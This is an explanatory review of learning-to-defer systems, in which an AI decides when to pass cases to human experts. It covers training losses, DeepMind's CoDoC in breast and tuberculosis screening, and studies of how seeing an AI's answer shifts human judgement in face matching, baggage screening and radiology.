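The second term applies only when the person was right, and it falls as the share of "defer" rises. When the person was wrong, the only way to reduce the loss is to increase the share of the true answer. Because the shares add up to 1, that increase has to come from the other options, including "defer". When the person was right, increasing the share of either the true answer or "defer" lowers one term but leaves less for the other option.

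To see where this competition ends, suppose 100 scans look alike to the network, 80 of them contain a tumour, and the radiologist was right about 75. The loss has then rewarded "tumour" 80 times, "no tumour" 20 times and "defer" 75 times, and it is lowest when the shares are in the same proportions. Out of 175 rewards, that gives 46% for "tumour", 11% for "no tumour" and 43% for "defer", so the AI classifies these scans itself. If only 60 of the 100 contain a tumour, the shares are 34%, 23% and 43%, and the AI defers. These are the right decisions for the two scans we started with.

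Mozannar and Sontag proved that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, minimising their surrogate loss gives the same decisions as the best possible rule. Statisticians call this property consistency. In their tests with small photographs, an earlier loss of the type that Madras and colleagues used never learned to defer. The classifier's loss on the training images kept falling towards zero while the person's stayed constant, so keeping a case always looked better than deferring it.

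They also added an adjustable weight, α, to the first term for cases the person got right. At α = 1 the loss is unchanged. A smaller α makes the classifier concentrate on the cases the person got wrong, and at α = 0 the classifier ignores the others.

### What joint training gains and loses

Estimating the two error rates separately, as Raghu and colleagues did, is also consistent. Joint training can still do better when the classifier is too simple to handle every case. Suppose a radiologist is perfect with one group of patients, and no simple classifier does well on both that group and another. A classifier trained on everybody will fit neither group well. It would be better to train it only on the second group's scans and leave the first group to the radiologist.

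In 200 simulations of this kind, joint training with α = 0 was on average 6.4 percentage points more accurate than separate training. The network was much more capable on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, and the advantage there was about one point. With only 2,000 training images, however, the advantage grew to almost eight points (70.1% against 62.3%). So the benefit is greatest when data are scarce or the model is weak, and it is probably small for a hospital with a strong model and plenty of records.

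Leitão (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, points out that a classifier trained jointly with a rejector specialises in the cases it keeps and is weak on those it defers, because training never rewards it for getting the deferred cases right. It therefore cannot advise the doctor on those cases or handle them when the doctor is ill or on strike. A hospital that wants the classifier to do either should train it on every case and add the rejector afterwards.

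Combining two decision-makers can be more unfair than using either alone, so testing each separately can miss the problem. Mozannar and Sontag tested this on 24,783 tweets, some of which contained hate speech or offensive language. They measured how much more often a system wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English than other tweets. The difference was 0.23 for the classifier and 0.03 for a simulated moderator designed to be fair. When the system estimated the confidence of each separately and chose the more confident one, the difference rose to 0.45.

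### CoDoC: adding deferral to a finished AI

Hospitals can seldom retrain a diagnostic AI, because regulators approve it in a fixed form and the manufacturer owns it. In *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) therefore left the diagnostic AI unchanged and trained a small second system to decide when to use the AI's answer. They called this second system CoDoC, short for Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow. Most of the team worked at Google or its AI laboratory DeepMind, and Google paid for the study.

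CoDoC learns from three facts about each past case:

- the score the diagnostic AI gave it
- the clinician's opinion
- the true diagnosis, for example from a biopsy

It never uses the image itself. It also does not need the clinician's opinion on a new case, because its job is to decide whether to ask for one.

Training starts with a cutoff above which the AI's score counts as a positive diagnosis. CoDoC then groups past cases by the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis, and estimates how the AI's scores are distributed in each of the four groups. It uses these estimates to calculate an "advantage function", the expected gain at each score from using the clinician's opinion instead of the AI's. CoDoC defers to the clinician at scores where this advantage is positive.

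For example, suppose the records cover 100 women with cancer and 9,900 without, and the AI's cutoff is 0.5. At scores around 0.4, the AI clears everyone, but clinicians caught seven cancers in this range and recalled nine healthy women. Deferring these cases would raise sensitivity by seven percentage points and lower specificity by about 0.09 points. At scores around 0.9, the AI flags everyone, but clinicians missed ten cancers in this range and correctly cleared 30 healthy women. Deferring these cases would lower sensitivity by ten points and raise specificity by only about 0.3 points.

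If sensitivity and specificity have equal weight, CoDoC should defer the cases around 0.4 and leave those around 0.9 to the AI. In this example, equal weight means that missing one cancer counts as much as raising 99 false alarms, but the hospital can choose a different ratio.

Small samples make the advantage function jagged, because a handful of cancers can push it above or below zero. Many different ranges then fit the past cases equally well but may perform very differently on new ones. CoDoC smooths the estimates by letting each past case count partly towards nearby scores, and uses a separate set of cases to choose how much smoothing to apply. Smoothing did better than a direct search for the best thresholds when data was scarce, and gave nearly identical results when it was plentiful. According to DeepMind's *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, a few hundred examples are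 typically enough.

### CoDoC's results in breast screening and tuberculosis

The largest breast-screening test used mammograms from 25,856 women at two English centres. Biopsies confirmed cancer in 414 of them within 39 months. In Britain two readers examine each mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements. CoDoC could either accept the AI's answer or send the mammogram through that whole process. In the main result, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than human reading of every mammogram, without missing more cancers. The number of human readings fell by 66%, from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman.

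| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC with double reading, set for fewer false positives | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| CoDoC with double reading, set to catch more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC with the first reader, set for fewer false positives | 64.4% | 96.5% |

Sensitivity looks low in every row because the count includes cancers found years after the mammogram, some of which may not have been visible at the time. The specificities in the table imply that false positives fell by about a fifth, so the 25% presumably comes from a slightly different setting. A fifth is still a substantial improvement, given that the readers also had two-thirds less to read.

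The other settings involve bigger trade-offs than the paper's summary suggests. When set to catch more cancers, CoDoC found about 14 more of the 414 cancers than double reading did, but it also recalled roughly 250 more healthy women. The paper describes this specificity as "non-inferior", but its margin for non-inferiority allowed specificity to drop by up to five percentage points, which would be enormous in screening. When CoDoC could defer only to the first reader, it needed a human reading for just 15% of mammograms. The paper calls this more accurate than double reading, but it would have missed about 13 more cancers.

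CoDoC also did well in the United States, where a single radiologist usually reads each mammogram. With an AI from different developers, it raised specificity from 84.5% to 90.9% at the same sensitivity and about halved the number of readings. But that test set contained only about 30 cancers, so a sensitivity of 96.7% means it missed one. On another American dataset, from a population absent from the diagnostic AI's training data, CoDoC detected 56.9% of cancers, compared with 50.0% for radiologists and 48.3% for the AI.

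In the British test, CoDoC improved sensitivity, specificity or both for every reader whose opinions it had not trained on, so its benefit was not limited to the doctors in its training records. It also deferred more mammograms from women over 70, for whom the AI was worse than the reader. CoDoC had no information about age, but the AI's scores apparently carried enough of it indirectly. For some groups, including the over-70s, CoDoC recovered much of the lost specificity but could not do better than the reader.

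The tuberculosis test used chest X-rays from 23,954 people at three screening centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh, to decide who needed a laboratory test of their sputum. CoDoC reduced false positives by 5 to 15% for three of five commercial AI products, with the same rate of missed cases. It needed a radiologist's opinion on roughly one X-ray in three or four. It did not significantly improve results for the other two products, which were the most accurate.

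To find out why, Dvijotham and colleagues gave CoDoC an unfair advantage by letting it choose up to ten separate ranges of scores in which to defer and training it on the test cases. It still did hardly any better than either of the two products alone. More data would not have helped, because there was almost no range of scores in which the radiologists were better judges. A system that used the X-rays themselves, rather than only their scores, might still find cases where radiologists do better. A hospital can run the same check on its own records before it buys a deferral system.

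### What old opinions cannot show

All of these results come from replaying old records. Like the simulations in the previous section, they assume that readers would judge a case the same way after an AI had passed it on. Such tests also cannot measure what happens when readers no longer see the easy cases (discussed in a later section), or whether staff would accept the AI's decisions on the cases it keeps.

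The diagnoses treated as true also depend partly on the old decisions. If the AI flagged a slow-growing cancer that the readers had dismissed, and nobody found it within 39 months, the AI's correct answer counts as a false alarm in the records. In the tuberculosis test, the products looked only for tuberculosis, while a radiologist may notice other diseases on the same X-ray. The figures don't include that benefit, which patients would lose whenever the AI decided alone.

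Dvijotham and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits, and DeepMind describes the settings as hypothetical and the work as theoretical. Only a prospective trial, in which readers work with the system as it runs, can measure the effect on patients. Breast screening now has several such trials, though they test other systems.

### Too few human decisions

CoDoC can learn from a few hundred cases because it uses only a single number from each. A system that uses whole images to learn where a person is likely to err needs far more cases. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) compared a standard learned system with a simpler method that needs no training for deferral. The simpler method sends each case to the expert who is best at telling apart the answers that the AI cannot rule out. This method used 1,500 images labelled by experts, while the learned system needed between about 11,400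 and 25,900 to beat it reliably, depending partly on whether its network had prior training.

Leitão notes that learning to defer usually requires every person's answer to every training case, while a normal workplace assigns each case to one person. Once the system is running, it also stops collecting human answers on the cases the AI keeps, so it can no longer detect whether people have become better or worse at them.

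Software can fill in some of the missing answers. Mozannar and Sontag took 5,000 photographs labelled by online workers and trained a model to predict when a typical worker would be wrong. They then used its predictions to train a deferral system on 50,000 photographs without workers' labels. The system was right 96.3% of the time, compared with 95.2% for the workers alone, and workers had to label only about half of the photographs. Comparing separate confidence estimates for the model and the workers gave 95.1% accuracy but deferred only a fifth of the photographs, so an organisation short of staff might reasonably prefer that method.

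The experts in a hospital also change as people join and leave. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen, 2025) trains a network to summarise an expert's style from a small set of past answers and predict whether that expert would be right about a new image. The network's predictions for every expert and training image then serve as substitute labels for training the deferral system. With about 50 labels per expert, the system came close to the accuracy of one trained on all the real labels, even for experts absent from the training data.

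The experts in that test were artificial. In most of the experiments, each expert was always right about eight of the ten categories and always wrong about the other two. The researchers deliberately used a poor classifier, with 76.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, because a good one would have left the experts little to do. Experts this consistent are surely easier to summarise from 50 answers than a real doctor, and the researchers warn that inconsistent answers in the small starting set can do disproportionate damage.

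In their experiments, when the experts knew only two categories, every version of the system did worse than the classifier alone, by between about 1 and 12 percentage points. The ideal rule can never do worse, because it can always leave the case to the classifier, but a learned rule has to estimate how good the expert is and may guess too high. An organisation should therefore check that its deferral system beats the AI alone, and not assume it from the theory.

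### Choosing among several experts

The ideal rule hardly changes when there are several experts. The system defers to the expert most likely to be right about the case, if that expert is more likely to be right than the AI. Training is harder, though. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) shows that Mozannar and Sontag's loss becomes distorted as the number of experts grows, because it adds a reward for every expert who was right.

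In the earlier example, 80 of 100 similar scans contain a tumour. With eight radiologists who are each right about 75 of the 100, the loss rewards "tumour" 80 times out of a total of 700, so its share drops from 46% to 11%. The model should still keep these scans, but each radiologist's share is almost as large, and a small error in training can put a radiologist ahead. The loss also gives the most weight to scans that many radiologists get right, which are mostly easy scans where it hardly matters who decides. A scan that six of the eight get right counts seven times as much as in ordinary training.

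One fix is to reward only one correct expert per case, but training then lowers the shares of the other experts who were right. A specialist in a rare disease can drop out of the rankings early in training and never return. Montreuil and colleagues instead give each expert a separate output, which estimates that expert's chance of being right without competing with the others. In their tests, this was the only method that remained stable as the number of experts grew and improved on the classifier alone in every real dataset. It in effect returns to the approach of Raghu and colleagues, who estimated each side's accuracy and compared the two.

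Because people have limited time, a case should not always go to the best expert for it. Leitão gives the example of a team in which one person is best at everything. A system that handles cases in order and always picks the best available person will fill that person's day with whatever arrives first, instead of saving them for the cases their colleagues would get wrong.

Most of these experiments used artificial experts, commonly built from CIFAR10H, a dataset with about 50 online workers' labels for each of 10,000 small photographs. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) divides the labels into three groups, treats each group as one expert, and adds errors so that each is good at only four of the ten categories. This fairly tests whether an algorithm can find an expert's strengths, but it doesn't show how strengths vary among real professionals, and it doesn't capture fatigue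 or reactions to being sent only hard cases.

### When the AI and the person each know something different

Deferral always ends with either the AI's answer or the person's, which wastes information when each has some that the other lacks. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. A patient has one of four equally likely conditions, and two yes-or-no facts together determine which. The AI gets the first fact from the patient's vital signs, and the doctor gets the second from talking to the patient. Each fact rules out only two conditions, so the AI and the doctor are each right half of the time.

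No rule for choosing between the AI and the doctor can be right more than 50% of the time, because the AI's one fact doesn't indicate which of them will guess correctly. But if the doctor tells the AI what the patient said, the two facts together give the right answer every time. The example is extreme, but the problem is common, because deferring to a person discards whatever the AI knew and the person did not.

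Pugnana and colleagues propose "learning to ask". Their system has an ordinary model and a second model that also takes human input. The system requests that input where the predicted improvement is largest. The input can be a doctor's diagnosis, a test result, or a statement of how sure the doctor is. Learning to defer is the special case in which the second model just repeats the human's answer.

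They tested this on about 4,400 chest X-rays that at least three physicians had each examined for four conditions. When the simulated doctor gave only a verdict of healthy or unhealthy, asking was no better than deferring. When the input was the share of physicians who had reported each condition, asking was up to about five percentage points more accurate.

That is weaker support than it seems, because the shares combine the opinions of at least three physicians while the simple verdict simulates only one, so some of the gain may come from having more doctors. The five-point gain occurred when the system deferred on about 90% of the X-rays. The system beat both the simulated doctor and the AI only when it deferred on at least 95%, which would save almost no work.

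*L2CU* (Pitawela, Carneiro and Chen, 2026) also combines the two answers, and adapts the combination to people new to the system. It groups past annotators by their typical mistakes, such as confusing horses with deer, and trains a separate model for each group. A newcomer labels a small set of images, which the system uses to match them to a group. That group's model then produces the final answer from the image and the newcomer's label. The model for people who confuse horses with deer can learn to give their "deer" labels less weight.

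This arrangement uses more of what the person and the software know, but it loses much of deferral's appeal. It saves no labour, because the person has to label every image, and the software makes the final decision. The software can also change a correct human answer to a wrong one, and Pitawela and colleagues measure these changes separately from the errors it corrects. The arrangement would not satisfy laws or hospital rules that require a human decision.

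A system can also leave the decision with a person but choose what information they get. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) trains a system to pick both an expert and a source of information for that expert, such as extra details of a suspicious payment, taking into account what each costs. The information can change which expert is best, because a document that is useless to one expert may help a colleague who normally does worse to do better than them.

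The method can learn from records with some documents missing, because buying every document for every training case would be expensive. It still requires data on how each expert would have done on every training case without any document. This is easy to collect from computer programs, which can answer thousands of old cases overnight, but a hospital would have to ask its doctors to read all the cases again.

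## How seeing the AI's decision changes the person's judgement

The person who receives a deferred case may know the AI's answer, its confidence, or only that it deferred. Any of this can change the person's own answer. The AI's answer is evidence, so seeing it may improve the person's judgement, but it may also lead them to repeat a mistake they would have avoided alone.

### What a handover can contain

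The AI can hand over the case and nothing else, such as two photographs or an X-ray. It can also add:

- a message that it deferred
- its provisional answer, such as "same person"
- a score, such as how similar it found two faces
- a marked region, such as a red rectangle around a suspected knife
- an explanation of its answer

These overlap. A rectangle around a knife reveals the AI's provisional answer, and often so does the fact that the case was sent to a person. If software clears the low-scoring bags and sends the rest to a screener, the screener knows that the software flagged every bag they see, even if the display leaves out the word "danger". The designer can only conceal the AI's answer by mixing in some bags that the software would have cleared. The random audits described earlier could supply them, though a small audit would leave the screener fairly sure that any given bag was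 flagged. If the AI instead defers only the cases with scores in a middle band, the person can infer from the deferral only that the AI was unsure.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to an early piece of information, whether from a machine, a colleague or one's own first impression. Both lead people to agree too often with an AI's answer when they see it first, so researchers can rarely tell them apart in experiments. But they suggest different remedies. Teaching people about the AI's mistakes might reduce automation bias, while changing the order in which people see information is a more natural remedy for anchoring.

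### A label changes how much similarity people demand

Much of the best evidence comes from face matching, in which people decide whether two photographs show the same person. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, gave 376 paid volunteers in Maryland 12 difficult pairs of faces on paper. They excluded 33 people who misjudged two control pairs of celebrities. Of the rest, 120 saw no labels, and 223 saw every pair labelled either "same person" or "different people". For each pair, half of the labelled group saw one label and half saw the other, so the labels gave no information about the right answer.

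| Label | Pairs of the same person judged "same" | Pairs of different people judged "same" | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 75% |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 73% |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 75% |

Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing such tasks, distinguishes two possible causes of these differences. It assumes that the viewer forms an impression of how similar each pair is, and answers "same" if that similarity exceeds a personal criterion. A label could make people worse at telling the two kinds of pair apart, or it could move the criterion.

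H is the share of same-person pairs that people judge "same", and F is the share of different-person pairs that they judge "same". Discrimination, or d′, is z(H) − z(F), where z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Guessing gives a d′ of zero. Psychologists call d′ "sensitivity", but that word has a different meaning elsewhere in this subject. The criterion is −½[z(H) + z(F)], and a higher value means that people require more similarity before answering "same".

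Discrimination was 1.39 without labels, 1.24 with "same" labels and 1.38 with "different" labels, differences small enough to be chance. The criterion was 0.05 with "same" labels and 0.27 with "different" labels, a gap too large to be chance. People could apparently tell the faces apart about as well with labels as without, but they needed less similarity to judge that the faces matched after being told that they did.

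In an earlier experiment, Fysh and Bindemann also found that labels swayed people, and they suspected that the labels drew attention away from the faces. If so, asking people to look harder might help, but a shifted criterion is harder to correct. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reports that even the people Fysh and Bindemann told to ignore the labels did better when the labels were right.

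Howard and colleagues told some volunteers that the labels came from a computer and others that they came from a person. More volunteers distrusted other people's ability to identify faces (18%) than a computer's (8%), yet the labels had almost the same effect in both groups. The effect therefore looks more like anchoring than special deference to machines.

The effect was modest, about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale of certainty, but it can matter for rare, serious errors. If these rates held at a border, an officer reviewing impostors would accept 25% of those the software had labelled "same" and 17% of those it had labelled "different". The officer would therefore be more lenient with the impostors who had fooled the software. Howard and colleagues also worry that officers may do the opposite and get used to explaining away failed matches, because most failed matches at a border have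 an innocent cause.

### People with an accurate AI still do worse than the AI

Labels that are wrong half of the time do not represent modern face recognition well. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, tested more accurate labels in five online experiments, with 608 people in the final samples. Participants judged 84 pairs of faces alone, then 84 more. During the second set, all except a control group saw a system's answer to each pair and were instructed to correct the system when they thought it was wrong.

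The researchers based the answers on a real neural network. It had matched every pair correctly, so they had to add errors. In most of the experiments, they added them to the pairs the network had found closest.

| System's accuracy | What was distinctive | People who saw its answers | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97.6% | Answer only | 53 | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| 97.6% | Answer and similarity score | 48 | 76.2% | 86.6% |
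| 92.9% | People knew its accuracy | 45 | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| 92.9% | People did not know its accuracy | 52 | 74.3% | 81.2% |
| 90.5% | Wrong on pairs people find easy | 38 | 75.3% | 82.9% |
| 90.5% | Wrong on pairs people find hard | 47 | 76.5% | 83.1% |

In every row, people improved but would have done better still by copying the system. In the first experiment, the system got two of the 84 pairs wrong, while the people it was helping got about 14 wrong. They must therefore have rejected a correct answer from the system on about 12 pairs or more.

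A simple formula helps in reading these results. Suppose a person adopts the AI's answer in a fraction f of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed, and does so equally often whether the AI is right or wrong. The person gains when the AI is right and they would have been wrong, and loses in the reverse case. The difference between the shares of these two kinds of case is just the difference between the two accuracies. So the person's accuracy changes by

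f × (AI's accuracy − person's accuracy)

In the first row of the table, the gain was 8 points and the difference in accuracy was 22 points, so f is about 36%. The other rows give values up to 50%. People behaved as if they gave way to a very accurate system in a third to a half of disagreements.

Deferring to the system more often would have raised the participants' accuracy but made them less useful as a check on it. The person is there to follow the system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, and the participants were not very good at telling which was which. Carragher and Hancock expected people to beat the system whose mistakes were easy to spot. Without help, at least 89% of people had correctly judged each pair that this system got wrong. But people became less accurate on those pairs when they saw the system's wrong answer, and as a group they still did worse than the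 system overall.

They didn't simply follow the system, however. When it was right on only 54.8% of pairs, their accuracy hardly changed, going from 73.9% to 73.6%. The same was true of a second group, which knew only that the system would be right on "most" pairs. People can apparently sense that a system is bad overall, even when they can't identify its individual mistakes.

The participants were members of the public paid £2.50 for an 18-minute task, and border officers would presumably take more care. But Carragher and Hancock cite earlier research in which passport officers were on average no better than untrained people at matching faces, with individual officers' accuracy ranging from 57% to 95%. The pairs that people found hard also tended to be close calls for the neural network, especially when both photographs showed the same person, so the software's errors are harder for anyone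 to catch.

### Bad advice does most damage on hard cases

Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo (2025), in *Human Response to Decision Support in Face Matching*, varied the difficulty of the faces as well as the accuracy of the advice. They recruited 320 people online and divided them into 16 groups of 20. Each person judged 30 pairs of faces, from either a normal set or a harder one. People answered first, then saw the machine's suggestion and similarity score, and could change their answers. Anyone who got more than 80% right earned a bonus.

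| Faces | Machine's accuracy | First answer correct | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95% | 71% | 80% |
| Normal | 5% | 64% | 61% |
| Hard | 95% | 58% | 65% |
| Hard | 5% | 54% | 38% |

The formula above implies that people judging normal faces deferred to the good machine in about 38% of disagreements and to the terrible one in about 5%. For hard faces, the figures were about 19% and 33%. People judging hard faces clearly lost most of their ability to reject bad advice, but with only 20 people in each group and widely varying scores, the results are too weak to show that they preferred it. In a survey afterwards, people who had judged normal faces rated the more accurate machines as more useful, while those who had judged hard faces rated good and bad machines about equally.

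The researchers made the AI wrong 95% of the time by inverting its scores, and no working product would be wrong that often. But an AI can still be confidently wrong about nearly everyone in a small group, such as patients with fluid around the lung but no chest tube. This is a particular problem for selective deferral, which deliberately sends people the hard cases.

Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues also tested a machine whose accuracy dropped from 95% to 50% and then to 5%. On the normal faces, when people didn't know that the machine had changed, their final answers were four points less accurate than their first ones. For people who received a notice at each change, the loss was one point, although they weren't told whether the machine had got better or worse. These groups were also small, but sending a notice takes so little effort that an organisation might as well do it whenever it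 updates its software.

### Scores and graded alarms

Showing a score with the AI's answer can indicate how sure the AI was, but there is only weak evidence that this helps people decide when to overrule it. When Carragher and Hancock added similarity scores to the system's answers, the apparent improvement was not statistically significant.

Kokje and colleagues tested a real face-matching model that was right on about 93% of pairs. In one of their experiments, 75 people saw only the model's answer for half of the pairs, and for the other half they also saw a similarity percentage. Seeing the percentage raised their accuracy by about one percentage point. It did not help them reject the model's wrong answers, and it made them more certain of their own answers.

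The model's wrong answers mostly had percentages close to the cutoff between "same" and "different", so a person who distrusted such percentages could have caught some of the errors. If people don't use the percentage this way, the software can defer the close cases to them without giving an answer.

In the same experiment, people were 29 percentage points less accurate on pairs where the model was wrong. Bad advice probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since a pair the model gets wrong may be hard for people too. Carragher and Hancock's last experiment gave a cleaner comparison, because some people saw a pair with the right answer and others saw the same pair with the wrong one.

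Kokje and colleagues also tested whether it matters how accurate people believe the AI to be. They told 94 people, mostly German students, that they were using three different systems, one 95% accurate, one 70% accurate and one of unknown accuracy, but all three were the same model. People's accuracy did not differ significantly between the three descriptions and was highest when they had no figure, so telling users how accurate a system is may achieve very little.

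Baggage screening offers another way of expressing uncertainty. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, compared two alarms in a simulated subway checkpoint where 30% of the bags contained a forbidden item. A binary alarm showed either "Danger" or "Safe". A likelihood alarm added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for cases where the system was less sure. With a system that was right 90% of the time, 100 bags would produce these messages:

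| Message | Bags with a forbidden item | Bags without one |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | 24 | 3 |
| Warning | 3 | 4 |
| Possible safe | 2 | 7 |
| Safe | 1 | 56 |

At 90% reliability, people did much worse with the likelihood alarm than with the binary alarm, even though the likelihood alarm gives strictly more information. Their discrimination was 1.87 with the likelihood alarm and about 2.8 with the binary alarm, compared with 2.56 for the system alone. Anyone who finds four messages confusing can treat "Warning" as "Danger" and "Possible safe" as "Safe", which turns the likelihood alarm back into the binary one. Zhou suggests that the extra messages caused stress and confusion without adding much useful information, and recommends graded alarms only for less reliable systems.

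The evidence for that recommendation is weak. The study analysed data from 18 graduate students, six at each level of reliability, and the two alarms did not differ significantly at 70% and 80% reliability. Zhou also excluded one participant for being less accurate than the system, which biases any comparison between people and the system in people's favour. The result does show that more information does not always produce better decisions. An operator should test a graded alarm on its own staff before installing it.

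A third mode in this experiment used selective deferral, hiding the bags that the system considered safe and showing people only the rest. Zhou did not compare performance in this mode with the others, but did ask participants how much they trusted it. They trusted it least at 70% and 80% reliability and most at 90%, although most of the differences in trust could have been due to chance. In interviews, people with the 70% system called the mode unacceptable. That seems reasonable, because the system would have hidden nine of every 30 forbidden items.

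Explanations could help by letting a person check the AI's reasons, but Kokje and colleagues cite several studies in other fields where they brought very limited benefits, and others where they increased trust even when they were misleading. Marked regions, discussed further in the section on airport security, can also mislead people.

### Answering before seeing the AI

If the AI's answer acts as an anchor, people could commit to their own answer before seeing it. The experiment by Fogliato and colleagues is especially useful because it tested this with professional veterinary radiologists. Eleven saw the AI's findings from the start, and eight saw them only after entering their own.

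The AI flagged findings that scored above 0.6. A finding that scores 0.61 is hardly more likely to be present than one that scores 0.59, so a sudden jump at 0.6 in how often radiologists reported findings would be a sign that they were responding to the flag. Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start reported 20% of the findings that scored just below 0.6 and 48% of those just above it. Those who answered before seeing it reported 25% and 40%. After fitting curves to all the scores, the researchers estimated a jump of 24 percentage points for the first group and 11 for the second. The second group hardly ever changed an answer after seeing the flags, so most of its jump presumably came from the X-rays. Subtracting that jump from the first group's gives a rough estimate of about 13 points for the flag's effect.

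The flags had little influence on whether radiologists reported findings that needed urgent care. When the AI flagged one of these, 67% of the radiologists who saw the flag from the start reported the finding, compared with 65% of those who answered before seeing it. For less serious findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. Perhaps radiologists examine an X-ray more independently when a mistake could kill the patient.

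On findings where the researchers expected experts to agree, radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's answer were more accurate than the others when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) but less accurate when it was right (94% against 96%). Because the AI was usually right, overall accuracy was nearly the same, at 90% for those who answered first and 91% for the others. The AI alone scored 94%. The study was too small to detect a one-point difference. Answering first did not take longer, as both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image.

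The bigger drawback was that the radiologists who answered first barely used the AI. They changed 70 of 10,560 answers, and only about 5% of those where they and the AI disagreed. They seem to have anchored on their own first answer instead of the AI's.

In the study by Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues, people judging hard faces also answered before seeing the AI's decision, but they abandoned many correct answers. Radiologists with a median of nine years' experience stood by their answers, perhaps because they were more confident than these members of the public, who were close to guessing. If so, asking for an answer first mostly protects the independence of people who are already confident.

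### Telling people only that the AI deferred

Telling people that the AI deferred can warn them that a case is difficult without suggesting an answer. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested this with photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. Most of these pictures are empty, and an animal can be a speck on the horizon. Volunteers working alone had labelled 96.1% of a test set correctly, and the AI 97.2%. The researchers let the AI defer the 1% of images on which it was least likely to outperform a person.

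Participants then judged 80 deferred images, 20 in each of four conditions: no message, a note that the AI had deferred, the AI's prediction, or both. Telling people that the AI had deferred, without showing its prediction, significantly improved their accuracy. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people can pay more attention to a task when they know it is needed.

The study's design made the AI's predictions look bad, though. The researchers chose the 80 images so that the AI was wrong on exactly half of them, which made its predictions no more useful than a coin toss. But in the practice round the AI had been right on nine images out of ten, so participants had learned to trust it. Hiding the predictions was therefore bound to look better than showing them.

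When an AI defers selectively, a person who knows that it is 97% accurate overall will probably expect its guess on a deferred case to be good too, but that guess may be close to a coin toss. A system that shows the AI's guess should therefore also show how often its guesses on deferred cases are right.

A note saying that the AI has deferred can do harm. The clinicians mentioned earlier missed more when an AI withheld its prediction than when they had no AI, perhaps because they took the lack of a prediction as mild reassurance. If so, the note acted as a label and shifted their criterion, and a hospital would do well to test the exact wording before relying on it.

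### Whether to show the AI's answer

The case for showing people the AI's answer is that it is evidence, often better than their own. In Carragher and Hancock's experiments, correct answers helped people most on the pairs they found hardest. Withholding the answer would have lowered participants' accuracy by 7 to 10 percentage points.

The reason to withhold the AI's decision is to keep the person's judgement independent, since a person who mostly follows the AI adds little to its answer. Answers that people give before seeing the AI's decision are also the only record of how good they are without its influence, which an organisation needs for setting thresholds and for learning to defer.

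The earlier formula helps to decide between them. Suppose a person is right 75% of the time and gives way to the AI in 40% of disagreements. If the AI is right on 95% of all cases, showing its answers raises the person's accuracy by 0.4 × 20, or 8 points, to 83%. But suppose the AI decides the easy cases itself and is right on only 60% of those it defers, while the person is still right on 75% of them. Showing its answers on the deferred cases then lowers the person's accuracy by 0.4 × 15, or 6 points, to 69%.

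So advice from the same AI can improve decisions under human sign-off and worsen them under selective deferral. People would avoid this loss if they followed the AI less on deferred cases, but the results on hard faces suggest that they often can't tell when to do so. An organisation using selective deferral should probably withhold the AI's provisional answer unless it has evidence that the AI is more accurate than its staff on the deferred cases. If the AI is more accurate, though, there seems to be little reason to defer those cases unless the law requires it or the person has other information.

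An intermediate option is for the AI to pass on the facts behind its answer without the answer itself. In the earlier example of the patient with four possible conditions, a doctor would need to hear what the vital signs showed, not the AI's guess. Another option is for the AI to give a score without a verdict. Kokje and colleagues describe a face-matching study by Mueller and colleagues in which people were no more accurate with scores alone than with plain "match" or "mismatch" answers, but their own answers were less biased.

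Carragher and Hancock suggest collecting the person's and the AI's judgements separately and combining them with a formula, which they call fusion. In earlier research, fusion was more accurate than either judgement alone, because the formula weighs the two more consistently than a person does. But fusion is not a form of deferral, and the person would still need a way to stop an absurd result.

### When two judgements beat the better one

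Studies often report that people do better with an AI than without it. An organisation that could let the AI decide alone needs a stricter comparison, between the person and the AI together and whichever of them does better alone.

If the person and the AI make independent errors, signal detection theory limits their joint discrimination to √(d₁² + d₂²), where d₁ and d₂ are their separate values of d′. Reaching this limit requires combining their evidence perfectly. The table applies the formula to some of the experiments above. Zhou did not measure unaided performance in the experiment, so the 2.0 for people alone is that study's rough estimate, and the joint results for baggage are also approximate.

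| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Theoretical limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, 97.6% system with scores | 1.6 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 4.3 |
| Faces, 90.5% system with easy errors | 1.6 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| Baggage, 70% system, binary alarm | 2.0 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Baggage, 80% system, binary alarm | 2.0 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Baggage, 90% system, binary alarm | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.2 |

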